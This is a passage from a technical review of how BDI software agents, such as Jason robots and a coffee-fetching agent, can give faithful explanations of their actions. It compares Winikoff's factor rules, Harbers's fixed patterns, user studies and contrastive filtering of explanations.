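| `ccond not(garbage(r1))@1` | That plan was available because the robot saw no garbage where it was. |
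| `desire checkslot_base@2` | At time 2 it adopted the plan for a slot with garbage. |
| `ccond garbage(r1)@2` | That plan was available because there was garbage. |
| `ncond not(garbage(r1))@2` | The plan of moving on was unavailable, since it required there to be no garbage. |
| `desire carry_to@2` | It was carrying out a plan for taking the garbage to the disposal point. |
| `desire take@2` | As part of this, it was carrying out a plan for taking hold of the garbage and delivering it. |
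| `desire ensure_pick_rec@2` | As part of that, it was making sure that it had picked the garbage up. |

The answer includes the fact that there was no garbage at time 1 and some at time 2, and gives each fact a separate role in the explanation, which a static tree could not do. The absence of garbage at time 1 is a reason for the pick-up because it led the robot to move on to the slot where it found some.

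Much of the list adds little, however. "There was garbage" and "it was not the case that there was no garbage" are the same fact, which the program reports once for the plan it adopted and again for the plan it couldn't adopt. The list would also grow with the length of the search. Each empty slot adds one desire and one condition, since every earlier round of checking led to the later ones. After *n* empty slots, the rules give 2*n* + 6 factors, which is eight for the run in the paper and 64 for a robot that finds its first garbage in the thirtieth slot. All 64 would be correct, but 58 of them would show only that the robot had been looking for a while.

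These are the names of plans, although the formal rule for desires requires goals. `checkslot_rec` and `checkslot_base` are both plans for the goal of checking the slots, so the goal's name would not show what the robot had decided to do at each point. The plan names do show this, much as "kitchen coffee" is more informative than "coffee". They suit a developer, but an explanation for anyone else would need a different level of description.

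The computed list contains no preference. Earlier in the paper, an informal answer for a cleaning robot includes a preference for taking the garbage to the bin over continuing to explore. This would be false for the robot in the case study, because its plan for moving on required there to be no garbage. Once it had found some, it could use only the other plan. The formal rules avoid this error, which is easy to make when writing an explanation by hand.

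The case study supports the rules better than it supports the whole process from run to explanation. The researchers translated the run by hand into the form that the explainer reads. Their software records traces from Jason without requiring programmers to change their own code, but the step that converts those traces for the explainer did not exist yet. They say the manual translation does not affect the correctness of the computation, which is reasonable if the translation is accurate. But the translator knows what the robot was supposed to do, and may fill in a plan instance from the program text instead of from the run. An automatic conversion, checked by changing beliefs and re-running the robot, would be a stronger test.

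### Can missing information make an explanation false?

Programmers seldom write down the preconditions and effects of actions in real Jason programs, although the rules could use this information. The explainer also ignores Jason's internal actions, such as sending a message, unless someone has modelled their conditions and effects or the trace shows what they did. It can follow simple rules for deriving beliefs, such as a rule that a room is dirty if it contains debris, but not rules that refer to themselves, depend on the absence of a belief or allow several derivations. It only partly covers plans that start when the agent gains or loses a belief, because the trace does not link the change in belief to whatever earlier action led to it.

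Winikoff and colleagues say that missing preconditions and effects can make explanations less detailed but never "unsound", and that their assumptions may let in additional factors but no incorrect ones. This is right in many cases. For example, if the coffee agent sends Ann a message and learns from her reply that she is in, an explanation that reports the belief and omits the message is less detailed but still true.

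A false factor can still get into the explanation in at least three ways. One is through the procedure that removes preconditions secured by earlier steps. Suppose the kitchen machine accepts either a card or a token, and the agent has fetched its card. The published procedure treats the alternatives separately. It removes "has a card" because an earlier step secured that, discards the now empty alternative, and keeps "has a token". The belief rule then adds "has a token" to the explanation, though the agent may never have had one. The paper calls the procedure sound because the earlier effects and the remaining condition are together enough for the precondition. Having both a card and a token is enough to operate the machine, but that doesn't mean the agent believed it had both. An easy fix is to drop the whole precondition once earlier steps have secured one alternative. The coffee example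 has no "either/or" preconditions, so the fault doesn't appear there.

Reused step names can also introduce incorrect factors into an explanation. The rules assume that each step appears in only one plan instance, so programmers have to rename steps that appear in more than one. Suppose the agent has adopted two plans, one for getting kitchen coffee and one for showing its card to a guard, and both contain the step `fetchCard`. When the agent fetches the card for the guard, the rule for desires finds the step in both plans and incorrectly reports the coffee goal along with the guard goal. A trace that recorded which intention each step belonged to would solve this without renaming.

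A false factor can also come from beliefs that the explainer cannot derive. Suppose Ann's office is an option only if Ann is free, and the agent infers that she is free if she is in and it knows of no meeting. This inference depends on the absence of a belief, so the explainer does not follow it. If the explainer looks for "Ann is free" in the stored beliefs and finds nothing, it will apply the rule for excluded options and report that she was not free, even if the agent had inferred that she was and preferred the kitchen. The paper says that the explainer deals with negative conditions only when the trace shows a check or a change of belief. This restriction would prevent the error if the trace stored the result of each check, but the explainer evaluates conditions from the stored beliefs instead. The error cannot arise for an agent that follows Jason's default order, because such an agent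 passes over an earlier plan only when that plan's condition fails.

Even with these repairs, an explanation could mislead by including an idle factor or omitting a precondition. An explainer can reduce the second risk by reporting what information is missing, for example "I can't tell what the message step required". The published rules produce the same kind of list whether or not the record is complete.

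### Plan order and preference

The rule for preferences works by elimination, which is valid only if the agent did choose by preference. Under the 2026 rules, a label in the tree indicates this, and whoever draws the tree decides whether to label a choice free or ordered. The label greatly changes the explanation of the fetched card, even when the actions and beliefs are identical. In the table below, whenever the agent follows an order, the plan for using its own card comes before the plan for using a colleague's.

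| How the agent chooses | Reasons besides the goal, its own card and the available staff card | Total factors |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | Ann was not in; preferred its own card to a colleague's; preferred the kitchen to the shop | 6 |
| In order: office, kitchen, shop | Ann was not in | 4 |
| In order: kitchen, office, shop | None | 3 |

The lower two rows describe ordinary Jason agents. If someone draws such an agent's tree with free choices, the function will return six factors, three of them about comparisons or exclusions that may have played no part.

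*AgentSpeaX* gives two answers to whether plan order is a preference. Its general rule produces a valuing whenever two plans were applicable and the agent preferred one of them. Winikoff and colleagues do not specify where the preference comes from, but they list plan order in the library as one possible source. Under this rule, the agent in the bottom row can say that it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The paper's stricter rule for Jason requires separate information about preferences, so the same agent's explanation does not mention the shop.

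One argument for the general rule is that the order may express a real preference, even if it is the programmer's. Another is that a listener who hears that the agent prefers the kitchen to the shop will correctly predict what it does whenever both are open.

But the listener will probably also assume that the agent compared the two on some ground, such as price. We can test whether it did by making kitchen coffee expensive and shop coffee free, then re-running the agent. An agent that compares prices may change its choice, while one that follows the file will still go to the kitchen. An agent that selects plans by their effects on values, as Cranefield and colleagues propose, does compare its options, and its trace can record the result.

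Programmers also order plans for reasons other than preference. They may place special cases before general ones, or end the list with a plan that has no condition and no steps, so that the goal succeeds when there is nothing left to do. Because that last plan is always applicable, a robot that has one would, under the general rule, report every time it checked a slot that it preferred checking to doing nothing.

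In a survey reported in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko found that participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations with valuings. This creates a strong temptation to claim a preference, but the trace of a default Jason agent offers less support for valuings than for any other factor.

The stricter rule is therefore the right one for Jason, but it leaves a gap. If someone asks the agent in the bottom row why it went to the kitchen when it had money for the shop, none of its three factors answers the question. The deciding fact was the kitchen plan's position in the file, which is not a desire, a belief or a valuing. An explainer could report that position: "The kitchen plan comes first in my list, and a staff card was available, so I took it." This answer passes the tests for truth, use and difference-making, since the agent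 would have gone to the shop if the shop plan had come first. The *AgentSpeaX* explainer already stores each plan's position, so it would need only one more kind of factor to give this answer.

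## The short explanations people give and prefer

Winikoff's rules produce six factors in answer to "Why did you fetch your card?", while most people would give one or two. Psychologists have described the kinds of reasons people give, and designers of BDI agents have run studies in which people write, choose or rank explanations of an agent's actions.

### How people explain behaviour

Bertram Malle, whose work supplied the desires, beliefs and valuings used so far, separates unintentional from intentional behaviour. People explain unintentional behaviour by its cause, as in Harbers and colleagues' example of a woman who woke up because she heard the alarm. For intentional behaviour, Malle distinguishes three kinds of explanation.

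| Kind | What it explains | Example from the coffee run |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Why the agent chose the action | "I wanted kitchen coffee." |
| Causal history of a reason | Where the agent's reasons came from | "My programmer gave me the goal of getting coffee." |
| Enabling factor | How the agent managed to do what it intended | "The coffee machine accepted my card." |

Reasons are the most common of these. A reason is part of the agent's own view of the situation, whereas the agent may know nothing about a causal history. The programmer's decision to put the kitchen plan first in the file is closest to a causal history.

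Malle and researchers on BDI agents use "enabling" differently. The researchers call a belief that made an action available, such as "I had my own card", an enabling belief. In Malle's terms, that belief is a reason because it entered into the choice, and the card itself is an enabling factor because the agent could not have worked the machine without it.

In Malle's account, as summarised by Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, beliefs and desires also serve different purposes in conversation. Listeners can often guess a desire from the action, since people in the same situation tend to want the same things, but beliefs are harder to guess. Citing a belief also suggests that someone deliberated, so speakers may cite beliefs to make a person look rational. An agent's explanation could have the same effect. "I went to the kitchen because a staff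 card was available" may suggest that the agent weighed several options, even if it took the first plan in its file.

People explain robots' behaviour with much the same concepts they use for humans. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) found that people judged everyday actions similarly whether a human or a humanoid robot performed them. De Graaf and Malle (2019) found that people use the same kinds of explanation for human and robot behaviour, though in slightly different proportions. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar and colleagues collected explanations of what self-driving cars did in traffic and asked other people to rate them. The raters scored explanations that gave the car a purpose higher than those about what would have happened in other circumstances.

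These findings are about the people giving the explanations, who would say that a car "wanted" to turn left whatever software was driving it. With a BDI agent, we can check whether the program had that goal.

### One or two reasons at a time

Some of the best evidence on the length of explanations comes from a 2009 study of eight instructors in the Royal Netherlands Navy. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues report it, along with two studies from 2010, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*. Each instructor spent about 20 minutes playing the officer in command during a ship fire in a virtual training program. BDI agents controlled three of the other characters. The instructors then explained 12 of these characters' actions in whatever way they thought would help a trainee.

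The instructors wrote 88 explanations, of which 62 gave one reason and 26 gave two, an average of 1.3 reasons each. Of the 114 reasons, the researchers classified 62 as goals and 52 as beliefs. They had no separate category for valuings, so the instructors may have expressed preferences that the results don't show.

In one of the 2010 studies, 30 people looked at a diagram of a virtual cook's goals and beliefs and marked the ones they would use to explain its actions. They could mark as many as they liked, but marked only 1.7 per action on average, or 1.5 excluding one participant who marked far more than the rest.

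One likely cause of this brevity is that "why?" can stand for several questions, and a speaker usually answers only one. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, Harbers and colleagues list five. In the coffee run, each has its own short answer:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What goal were you trying to achieve? | "I wanted kitchen coffee." |
| Why did you want that? | "I wanted coffee, and the kitchen was my best option." |
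| Why does fetching a card help? | "The kitchen machine needs one." |
| Why did you do it then? | "Getting a card is the first step of the plan." |
| Why that and not something else? | "Ann was out, and I preferred my own card to a colleague's." |

A speaker who knows which question the listener means can be brief without leaving out anything the listener needs. The instructors were writing for trainees who would know the scenario, so they didn't need to mention that the ship was on fire. A program has to infer what its listener already knows, or ask.

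### Five fixed patterns

Harbers, Broekens and their co-authors built short explanations from fixed patterns. Each pattern selects one item by its position relative to the action in the goal-plan tree. The table applies the patterns to two actions in the coffee run, using the names G+1, G+2, B+1, B+2 and Gnext from *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*.

| Pattern | Why did you fetch your own card? | Why did you go to the kitchen? |
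|---|---|---|
| Parent goal (G+1) | "I wanted a staff card." | "I wanted kitchen coffee." |
| Goal two levels up (G+2) | "I wanted kitchen coffee." | "I wanted coffee." |
| Enabling belief (B+1) | "I had my own card." | Nothing to report |
| Belief one level higher (B+2) | Nothing to report | "A staff card was available." |
| Next step (Gnext) | "I was going to the kitchen next." | "I was going to get coffee there next." |

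The usefulness of a pattern depends on where the action is in the tree. The parent goal explains the walk to the kitchen well but explains fetching the card poorly, since an agent that fetches a card presumably wants one. The next-step pattern correctly links the walk to the coffee, but it wrongly suggests that the agent needed the card for the walk, when it needed the card for the machine afterwards. Two cells are empty because Winikoff's tree attaches conditions to options and not to the steps of a sequence.

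Neither column mentions Ann, the shop or the colleague's card. The patterns use only what is above the action in the tree and what comes next, so they can't explain why the agent passed over an alternative. This makes them much less informative than Winikoff's rules. Winikoff also says the earlier work did not link itself to evidence on how people explain themselves. That is a little harsh, since *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* discusses Malle's account. But the positions in the tree do not come from Malle, whose theory does not specify which belief or goal a speaker will pick.

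### Which patterns people chose

In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer compared four of the patterns with 20 participants who had no experience of the task. The participants read about a house fire and 16 actions taken by the leading firefighter. For each action, they chose which of the agent model's explanations they found most useful for understanding the firefighter's job. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to each pattern.

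| Type of action | Parent goal | Goal two levels up | Enabling belief | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several that must all be done, in any order | 25% | 16% | 50% | 9% |
| One option chosen from several | 8% | 8% | 85% | 0% |
| Step in a fixed sequence | 43% | 14% | 34% | 10% |
| Done only if a condition holds | 2% | 2% | 97% | 0% |

People preferred the enabling belief by a wide margin when the agent might have done something else. If a firefighter takes an action only under certain conditions, a novice can learn what was special about this occasion from the belief but not from the goal. For steps in a sequence, where the agent had no choice to make, people were more interested in the purpose of the sequence.

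The other study from 2010, by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, used a virtual cook making pancakes. Its 30 participants already knew how to make them. Each rated explanations of 11 actions for naturalness and usefulness, on a scale of 1 to 5. One group of ten saw only parent goals, another only enabling beliefs and another only next steps. These are the average ratings for usefulness, without one action that the researchers excluded:

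| Type of action | Parent goal | Enabling belief | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several that must all be done, in any order | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| One option chosen from several | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Step in a fixed sequence | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The two studies got different results for choices between options. The firefighting novices overwhelmingly picked the belief, while the cooks rated the goal higher. The naval instructors, who were also experts, mostly picked goals too, but they judged only sequences and sets of actions that all had to be done.

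Harbers and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the task explains the difference. An expert may care more about the bigger picture, or may not realise how easily a trainee can guess the goal. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in method. The novices compared four explanations of the same action side by side, whereas each cook saw only one kind. With ten people in each group, some of the difference could also be due to who happened to be in them.

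The cooks didn't rate any of the patterns very highly. The best single reasons for the three types of action scored 3.4, 3.0 and 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. Harbers and colleagues describe these scores as above an average of 2.5, but the middle of the scale is 3. When the cooks made their own selections from the diagram, they often chose both a belief and a goal. Broekens and colleagues concluded that the explanation of every action seemed to need at least one element besides the action's parent goal.

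### The combined rule

The resulting guideline is to give the parent goal and the enabling belief together. If the action is one option among several, the explanation should use the goal two levels up, because the parent goal isn't informative enough. In the example from *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop" is useless, and "because I want to buy ingredients" is better. If a goal requires all of its actions and is a step in a sequence, the explanation should add the next goal.

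Fetching its own card is one of two options for the coffee agent, so the combined rule gives "I wanted kitchen coffee, and I had my own card." Both parts are among Winikoff's six factors. Whether these two are enough depends on how the agent chose:

- For an agent that takes the first available plan in its file, with the kitchen plan first, the answer is nearly complete. The full explanation has only one more factor, which is that a staff card was available.
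- For the office-first agent, the answer is misleading, because it hides that the kitchen was only the agent's second choice.

The same sentence can therefore be a good summary of one agent and a misleading summary of another, and the rule doesn't distinguish the two cases. An explainer would have to compute the full explanation before deciding what it can safely leave out.

Harbers and colleagues also suggest adding background beliefs to the agent's plans to make its explanations more informative. The agent would always hold these beliefs, so they would not change what it does. For example, a programmer could add "the kitchen machine works" to the condition of the kitchen plan. An explanation that cites this belief can be faithful if the interpreter checks the new condition. The agent would then stop going to the kitchen if it came to believe that the machine was broken, so the explanation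 would pass a re-run. If the programmer only attached the sentence as a comment for the explainer to print, the agent would go to the kitchen even if it believed the machine was broken, and the stated reason would be false.

### When longer answers were available

None of the experiments with fixed patterns asked people to judge a long explanation. Winikoff and Sidorenko object to limiting explanations to a single belief or goal. If researchers assume that explanations should be short and test only short ones, they can't find out whether people would prefer longer ones. Harbers and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, since they acknowledged testing only single elements and recommended two. The objection doesn't affect their evidence that people *give* short explanations, but people may want to hear more than they would say themselves.

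Two surveys offered a wider choice. In the first, Winikoff and colleagues recruited 109 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and described the coffee scenario to them. Each participant saw the agent get coffee from one of the three sources and ranked five explanations. These are the examples the researchers give, which fit a visit to Ann's office:

| What the explanation contains | Example |
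|---|---|
| A valuing and a belief | "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money." |
| A general valuing | "This is the best possible coffee available." |
| A specific valuing | "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop." |
| Beliefs | "I've no money; Ann was in her room." |
| A goal and an enabling belief | "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room." |

Participants preferred two explanations, the specific valuing and the combination of a valuing and a belief, to the other three. In two of the three groups, they also preferred the combination to the specific valuing. The general valuing ranked last except among participants who saw the agent go to the shop, which had the best coffee.

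Explanations that pair a goal with an enabling belief, the pattern from Harbers's work, did poorly. But this was a hard test for the pattern, because participants already knew that the agent wanted coffee, so stating the goal gave them no new information. The pattern is more informative for an action such as fetching a card, where an observer may not know the goal.

The second survey, by Winikoff and Sidorenko, had 74 participants. They imagined a phone assistant called SAM that knows they get home by walking, cycling or taking the bus. One day SAM buys them a bus ticket without being asked, although they usually walk or cycle. The longest of the five explanations has four parts:

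- **Beliefs:** no bicycle was available, and there was money for the bus.
- **Valuing:** the bus was faster than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.
- **Link:** the user needed a ticket to catch the bus. This is a preparatory reason of the kind that the 2021 function computes.
- **Desire:** SAM wanted to let the user catch the bus.

Participants liked the explanation that combined the beliefs and the valuing best. The full explanation and the valuing alone tied for second, and the beliefs alone and the beliefs with the desire tied for last. Participants also rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each explanation was, and none scored significantly higher than the beliefs with the valuing on any of these.

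Winikoff and Sidorenko then estimated the effect of each component. A valuing multiplied the odds that participants would prefer an explanation by about 11, beliefs by 2.3 and a desire by 1.7, while a link cut the odds by about two thirds. The figure for valuings may be too high. Two of the explanations gave the same beliefs, but one added a valuing, and the separate estimates for the two imply odds of about 4.7 to 1 in favour of the one with the valuing. Valuings still had the largest effect. The estimate for links is also uncertain, as the researchers acknowledge, because only the longest explanation contained a link, and people may have disliked that explanation's length.

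They conclude that single-factor explanations are too short. Their results support a narrower claim, because the valuing alone is a single factor and did as well as the full explanation. In their wording of the full explanation, the valuing takes 27 words, against 8 for the two beliefs. The lowest-ranked explanations didn't compare the options. "I had money" explains how SAM could buy a ticket, but the user wants to know why SAM didn't leave them to walk.

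Kopecka, Such and Luck more directly compared explanations that give one reason with explanations that give two. Their 468 participants saw 28 actions of a household robot, each explained by a belief, a goal, both together, or a restatement of the action, and rated each explanation's usefulness from 1 to 7. For example, the belief given for preparing a meal was that it was close to a usual mealtime. Every action appeared with every kind of explanation across the four versions of the questionnaire, so no kind could score higher just because it was paired with actions that are easier to explain. The belief and the goal together were rated the most useful overall, as Harbers and colleagues had expected. The study did not include valuings or longer explanations.

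The evidence therefore favours giving two or three well-chosen reasons rather than one, and adding a comparison when the agent had a choice. It gives little support for listing all six factors and none for a fixed limit of one. These surveys varied which components an explanation contained, but did not shorten a long explanation to fit a particular question, as Winikoff's 2026 experiment on contrastive answers did.

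### True selections and reconstructions

One way to produce a short explanation is to take the full list of reasons from the trace and leave some out, which gives a true selection. Another is to look at the action and work out what would make sense of it, which gives a reconstruction. A reconstruction may happen to be right, and it may use exactly the same words as a true selection.

The naval instructors reconstructed the reasons for the characters' actions from their own knowledge of firefighting. The researchers counted and classified these reasons but didn't report whether they matched the agents' actual beliefs and goals. A designer can therefore use the average of 1.3 reasons to judge how long a natural explanation is, but not how many reasons a faithful one needs.

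People may do no better when they explain their own behaviour. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their choices, and instead give reasons that seem plausible for someone in their situation. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned the pair's position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

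Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found something similar when they asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. They sometimes secretly handed people the other photograph before asking them to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps and readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the substituted face had.

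Critics accept that such mistakes happen but dispute how much they prove:

- Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected to inferring an individual's error from a difference between groups. Position may have affected the shoppers as a whole without affecting a particular shopper who denied it.
- Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that reports can be accurate when people describe what they are attending to at the time. Reports are less reliable when people have to work out afterwards why they did something.
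- Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) questioned whether position was the immediate reason for the shoppers' choices. If people look from left to right and favour the latest pair when they see no difference, the position affects the outcome through the order of inspection. A shopper who denies choosing a pair because it was on the right may then be correct.

Some of these problems don't arise with a BDI agent. Psychologists have to compare groups of shoppers because they can't return one shopper to the moment before the choice and rearrange the stockings. A tester can re-run the same agent with its plans in a different order, and an explainer with a trace doesn't have to guess how the agent chose. These advantages are lost if the explainer ignores the trace and imitates the way people talk. For example, if a default Jason agent took the first plan in its file but says it preferred kitchen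 coffee, its explanation is like the shoppers'.

The rankings can't reveal when an explanation cites something that wasn't a reason for the agent's choice, as the coffee survey shows. In the examples for Ann's office, the agent had no money and couldn't have bought coffee at the shop. Under Winikoff and colleagues' rules, the explanation should therefore cite the lack of money rather than a preference over the shop. Participants still ranked an explanation containing "cheaper than in the shop" among the best two, although this fact about the coffee played no part in the choice.

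An experiment on whether people can tell a true selection from a plausible reconstruction would have to offer both, with similar length and detail, and keep a trace to check them against. For a default Jason agent, people could choose between "The kitchen plan comes first in my list" and "I preferred the kitchen because it is cheaper." Given how strongly participants favoured valuings, many would probably choose the second, which is false.

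## Shortening an explanation by asking "why this rather than that?"

An explainer that shortens a full explanation needs a rule for what to leave out. The fixed patterns choose reasons by their position in the tree, regardless of what the listener wants to know. A better rule can come from the alternative the listener names in their question. If someone asks "Why did you fetch your own card rather than a colleague's?", the agent can leave out any reason that has no bearing on the choice between the two cards.

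Questions of this form are contrastive. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the thing that happened the "fact" and the alternative that did not happen the "foil".

### Why a contrast justifies leaving things out

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they mention only the first.

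In one of his examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. They may mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than open the window" or "rather than let Michael open it". "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is just as good a reason for that. A reason that counts equally for the fact and the foil can't explain why one happened instead of the other.

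Lipton argued that this usually makes contrastive questions easier to answer than plain ones. Miller illustrates this with a program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. Six legs are enough to explain why it labelled an animal a beetle instead of a spider, although many six-legged animals are not beetles. To explain the label without a contrast, the program would have to give all the other features that make the animal a beetle. Lipton added that the fact and the foil need to have largely the same history, because otherwise there are too many differences to choose from. The two staff cards meet this condition, since everything before the choice of card is the same for both.

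The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation supports the same practice. He held that cooperative speakers follow four maxims: say only what you believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear. The maxim on truth corresponds roughly to faithfulness. An explainer who follows the maxims on quantity and relevance leaves out whatever isn't needed to answer the question.

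Listeners expect speakers to follow these maxims, so an irrelevant reason can mislead them. In an experiment that Miller describes, Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. When they added irrelevant facts about the student, people made less extreme predictions in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later study, in which people knew that the facts had come up at random. People in the first experiment had apparently assumed that nobody would mention a fact unless it mattered. Likewise, a listener who hears "Ann was out" from the kitchen-first agent assumes that this fact mattered.

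Van Bouwel and Weber dispute the claim that every why-question has a foil. They argue that people also ask about plain facts, typically out of curiosity, and then need the whole chain of causes.

Miller also suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better when the aim is to build trust. Giving such an explanation would break Grice's maxim on truth and put plausibility ahead of faithfulness. The argument for leaving things out of an explanation doesn't depend on this suggestion.

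### Filtering the six coffee factors

Winikoff uses a contrastive question to filter the full explanation. The filter depends on where the action and the foil split in the goal-plan tree, which is at the lowest goal above both of them. For the two cards, this is the sub-goal of getting a staff card.

| Kind of factor | What the filter keeps |
|---|---|
| Goals above the action | Goals that are not also above the foil |
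| Preconditions | Those of the action itself, but not those of earlier actions |
| Conditions of chosen options | Conditions on the action's side of the split |
| Failed conditions of excluded options | Those at the split or below it, on the action's side |
| Preferences | Those at the split or below it, on the action's side |

If the agent goes through its options in a set order, the filter also drops the failed conditions of any options that come before the foil. The rule for preconditions relies on Grice. Winikoff argues that a listener who asks about an action indicates that it was the first thing they didn't expect, so the agent doesn't need to explain how it got that far.

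Here is what the filter does to the six factors when the listener asks about a colleague's card:

| Factor | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted kitchen coffee | No | Either card would serve this goal |
| Had its own card | Yes | It is a precondition of fetching that card |
| A staff card was available | No | It made the kitchen an option, whichever card the agent used |
| Ann was not in her office | No | It concerns a choice above the split |
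| Preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes | It concerns the choice at the split |
| Preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | It concerns a choice above the split |

The answer to "Why your own card rather than a colleague's?" is "I had my own card, and I preferred it to a colleague's." Re-running the agent supports this selection of reasons. If the tester takes away the agent's card or reverses its preference, the agent uses a colleague's. If the tester puts Ann back in her office, the office-first agent fetches neither card. Her absence affected whether the agent fetched a card, but not which one it chose.

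The filter works less well for other foils. If the listener asks, "Why did you fetch your own card rather than go to the shop?", the split is the goal of getting coffee, and the filter keeps all six factors. Two of them, Ann's absence and the preference for the agent's own card, have nothing to do with the shop. They stay because the filter keeps every exclusion and preference at or below the split, whichever option it concerns. A stricter filter would keep only the exclusions and preferences that concern the foil, leaving four factors. It would also stop the kitchen-first agent from mentioning Ann.

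Leaving out what the fact and the foil have in common can also mislead a listener who doesn't know it. Suppose the agent needs to show a guard a staff card, and either its own or a colleague's will do. If someone asks why it fetched its own card rather than the colleague's, it will give the same two reasons as on a coffee run. Both are true, but a listener who thinks the agent is getting coffee will go on thinking so. The explainer can prevent this by adding the shared goal: "I needed a card to show the guard, and I preferred my own."

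A default Jason agent has no preference to report, so its only explanation after filtering is "I had my own card". This is true but doesn't answer the question, because a colleague's card was also available.

### Valid foils and unstated foils

Intuitively, a valid foil is an action that the agent did not do but could have done instead of the one in question. Checking this directly would require searching through possible runs, so Winikoff uses a test on the tree. The action and the foil must belong to different options of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its option.

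In the coffee example, the agent fetches its own card, and this action has three valid foils: fetching a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Paying at the shop is not a valid foil, because the agent would have to walk there first. Going to Ann's office counts even though Ann was out, which is sensible since the listener may be asking because they thought she was in.

If the listener asks only "Why did you fetch your own card?", the program has to consider all three foils. It works out the answer for each and combines them, dropping a factor only if it is irrelevant to every valid foil. Here the combined answer contains all six factors, because the answer for the shop foil already includes them all. According to Miller, Lipton showed something similar about human explanation, that answering "Why P rather than not-P?" amounts to giving all the causes of P.

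For other actions, such as the walk to the kitchen, the combined answer is empty. The walk is the second step of the kitchen plan, so it is not a possible first action of any option and has no valid foil. By Winikoff's reasoning, anyone who wonders about the kitchen should have asked about the card. But someone who first saw the agent in the corridor may well ask, "Why are you going to the kitchen?" and mean "rather than to the shop". An explainer should then go back to the choice that led to the walk, or give the full explanation.

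People are good at inferring an unstated foil from language and tone. Miller suggests that a program might use eye gaze, gestures or what was abnormal about the event. When there are only three candidates, it is simpler for the program to ask, "Do you mean rather than a colleague's card, Ann's office or the shop?" Winikoff also recommends letting users name the foil.

### Comparing plans directly

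Winikoff's filter needs a goal-plan tree. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan* (2026), work directly from an agent's AgentSpeak plans and its trace. Given an event and a foil, their method has four main steps:

1. Find the plan that produced the event.
2. Search the library for plans that contain the foil. If there are several, take the one whose trigger and context condition are most similar to those of the actual plan.
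3. List the conditions that the foil plan requires and the actual plan does not.
4. For each of these conditions, search back through the trace from the moment the agent adopted the actual plan, and find the last event that made the condition false.

In their main example, a household robot orders five beers instead of taking one from the fridge. The plan for taking one requires the robot to believe there is beer in the fridge. The trace shows it lost this belief when it reached the fridge, just before it placed the order. Winikoff's filter would report that there was no beer in the fridge. Ex-Plan reports the event that removed the belief, which would help a developer who suspects a faulty sensor.

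The plan for taking a beer also requires that the robot isn't already holding one, which the ordering plan does not. Under the published definition this is another difference between the plans, but Davies and Esfandiari list only the condition that there is beer in the fridge. The omission is harmless here because the robot was not holding a beer, so the last step would find no event that made the condition false.

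The last event may not be enough to explain a choice. For example, suppose a self-driving car turns left instead of right after receiving a report of heavy traffic. The right-turn plan requires the belief that the car's route goes right, and the trace shows when the car dropped that belief. "I turned left because my route no longer went right" is true, but the passenger learns almost nothing from it. A useful explanation would mention the traffic report. Ex-Plan can follow a change of belief back to its cause, but only if the trace records the links between events, plans and intentions.

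The method also works only if there is an event to find. If the coffee agent never had any information about Ann, no event made "Ann is in her office" false, so Ex-Plan has nothing to report. It can't answer the question about the two cards either, because the plan for using a colleague's card was available. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge this limit. When both plans are available, the trace would also have to record why the agent selected one.

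Ex-Plan's developers tested it on three short programs, including one for a cleaning robot that skips a crowded dining room, and chose the foils themselves. They ran the programs on their own small interpreter rather than Jason, and did not test the answers on people.

### How much shorter the answers are

To measure how much this shortens explanations, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, with two to five branches per goal. He based these limits on the tree for Broekens and colleagues' virtual cook. For every action in a tree, he compared the full explanation with the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

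Some full explanations had 25 factors. For full explanations with more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly constant, so the filter removed more factors from longer explanations. The filter also produced much shorter answers for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

The result follows from the rules, because full explanations grow mainly by including goals high in the tree and the preconditions of earlier actions, and the filter removes both. Similar filtering should remove most of the 64 factors for the robot that finds garbage in the thirtieth slot. But Winikoff defines the filter only for trees that contain each plan once, so someone would first have to extend it to plans that run repeatedly.

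The exact figures may overstate the savings. In the published code for the random trees, actions have preconditions but no effects, so no action can secure a precondition for a later one. The full explanations therefore include preconditions that the rules would drop in a more realistic tree. The test also assumes that the program knows the foil, so it does not measure the combined answers used when the foil is unstated. For the coffee agent's card, the combined answer saved nothing.

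### What people made of the answers

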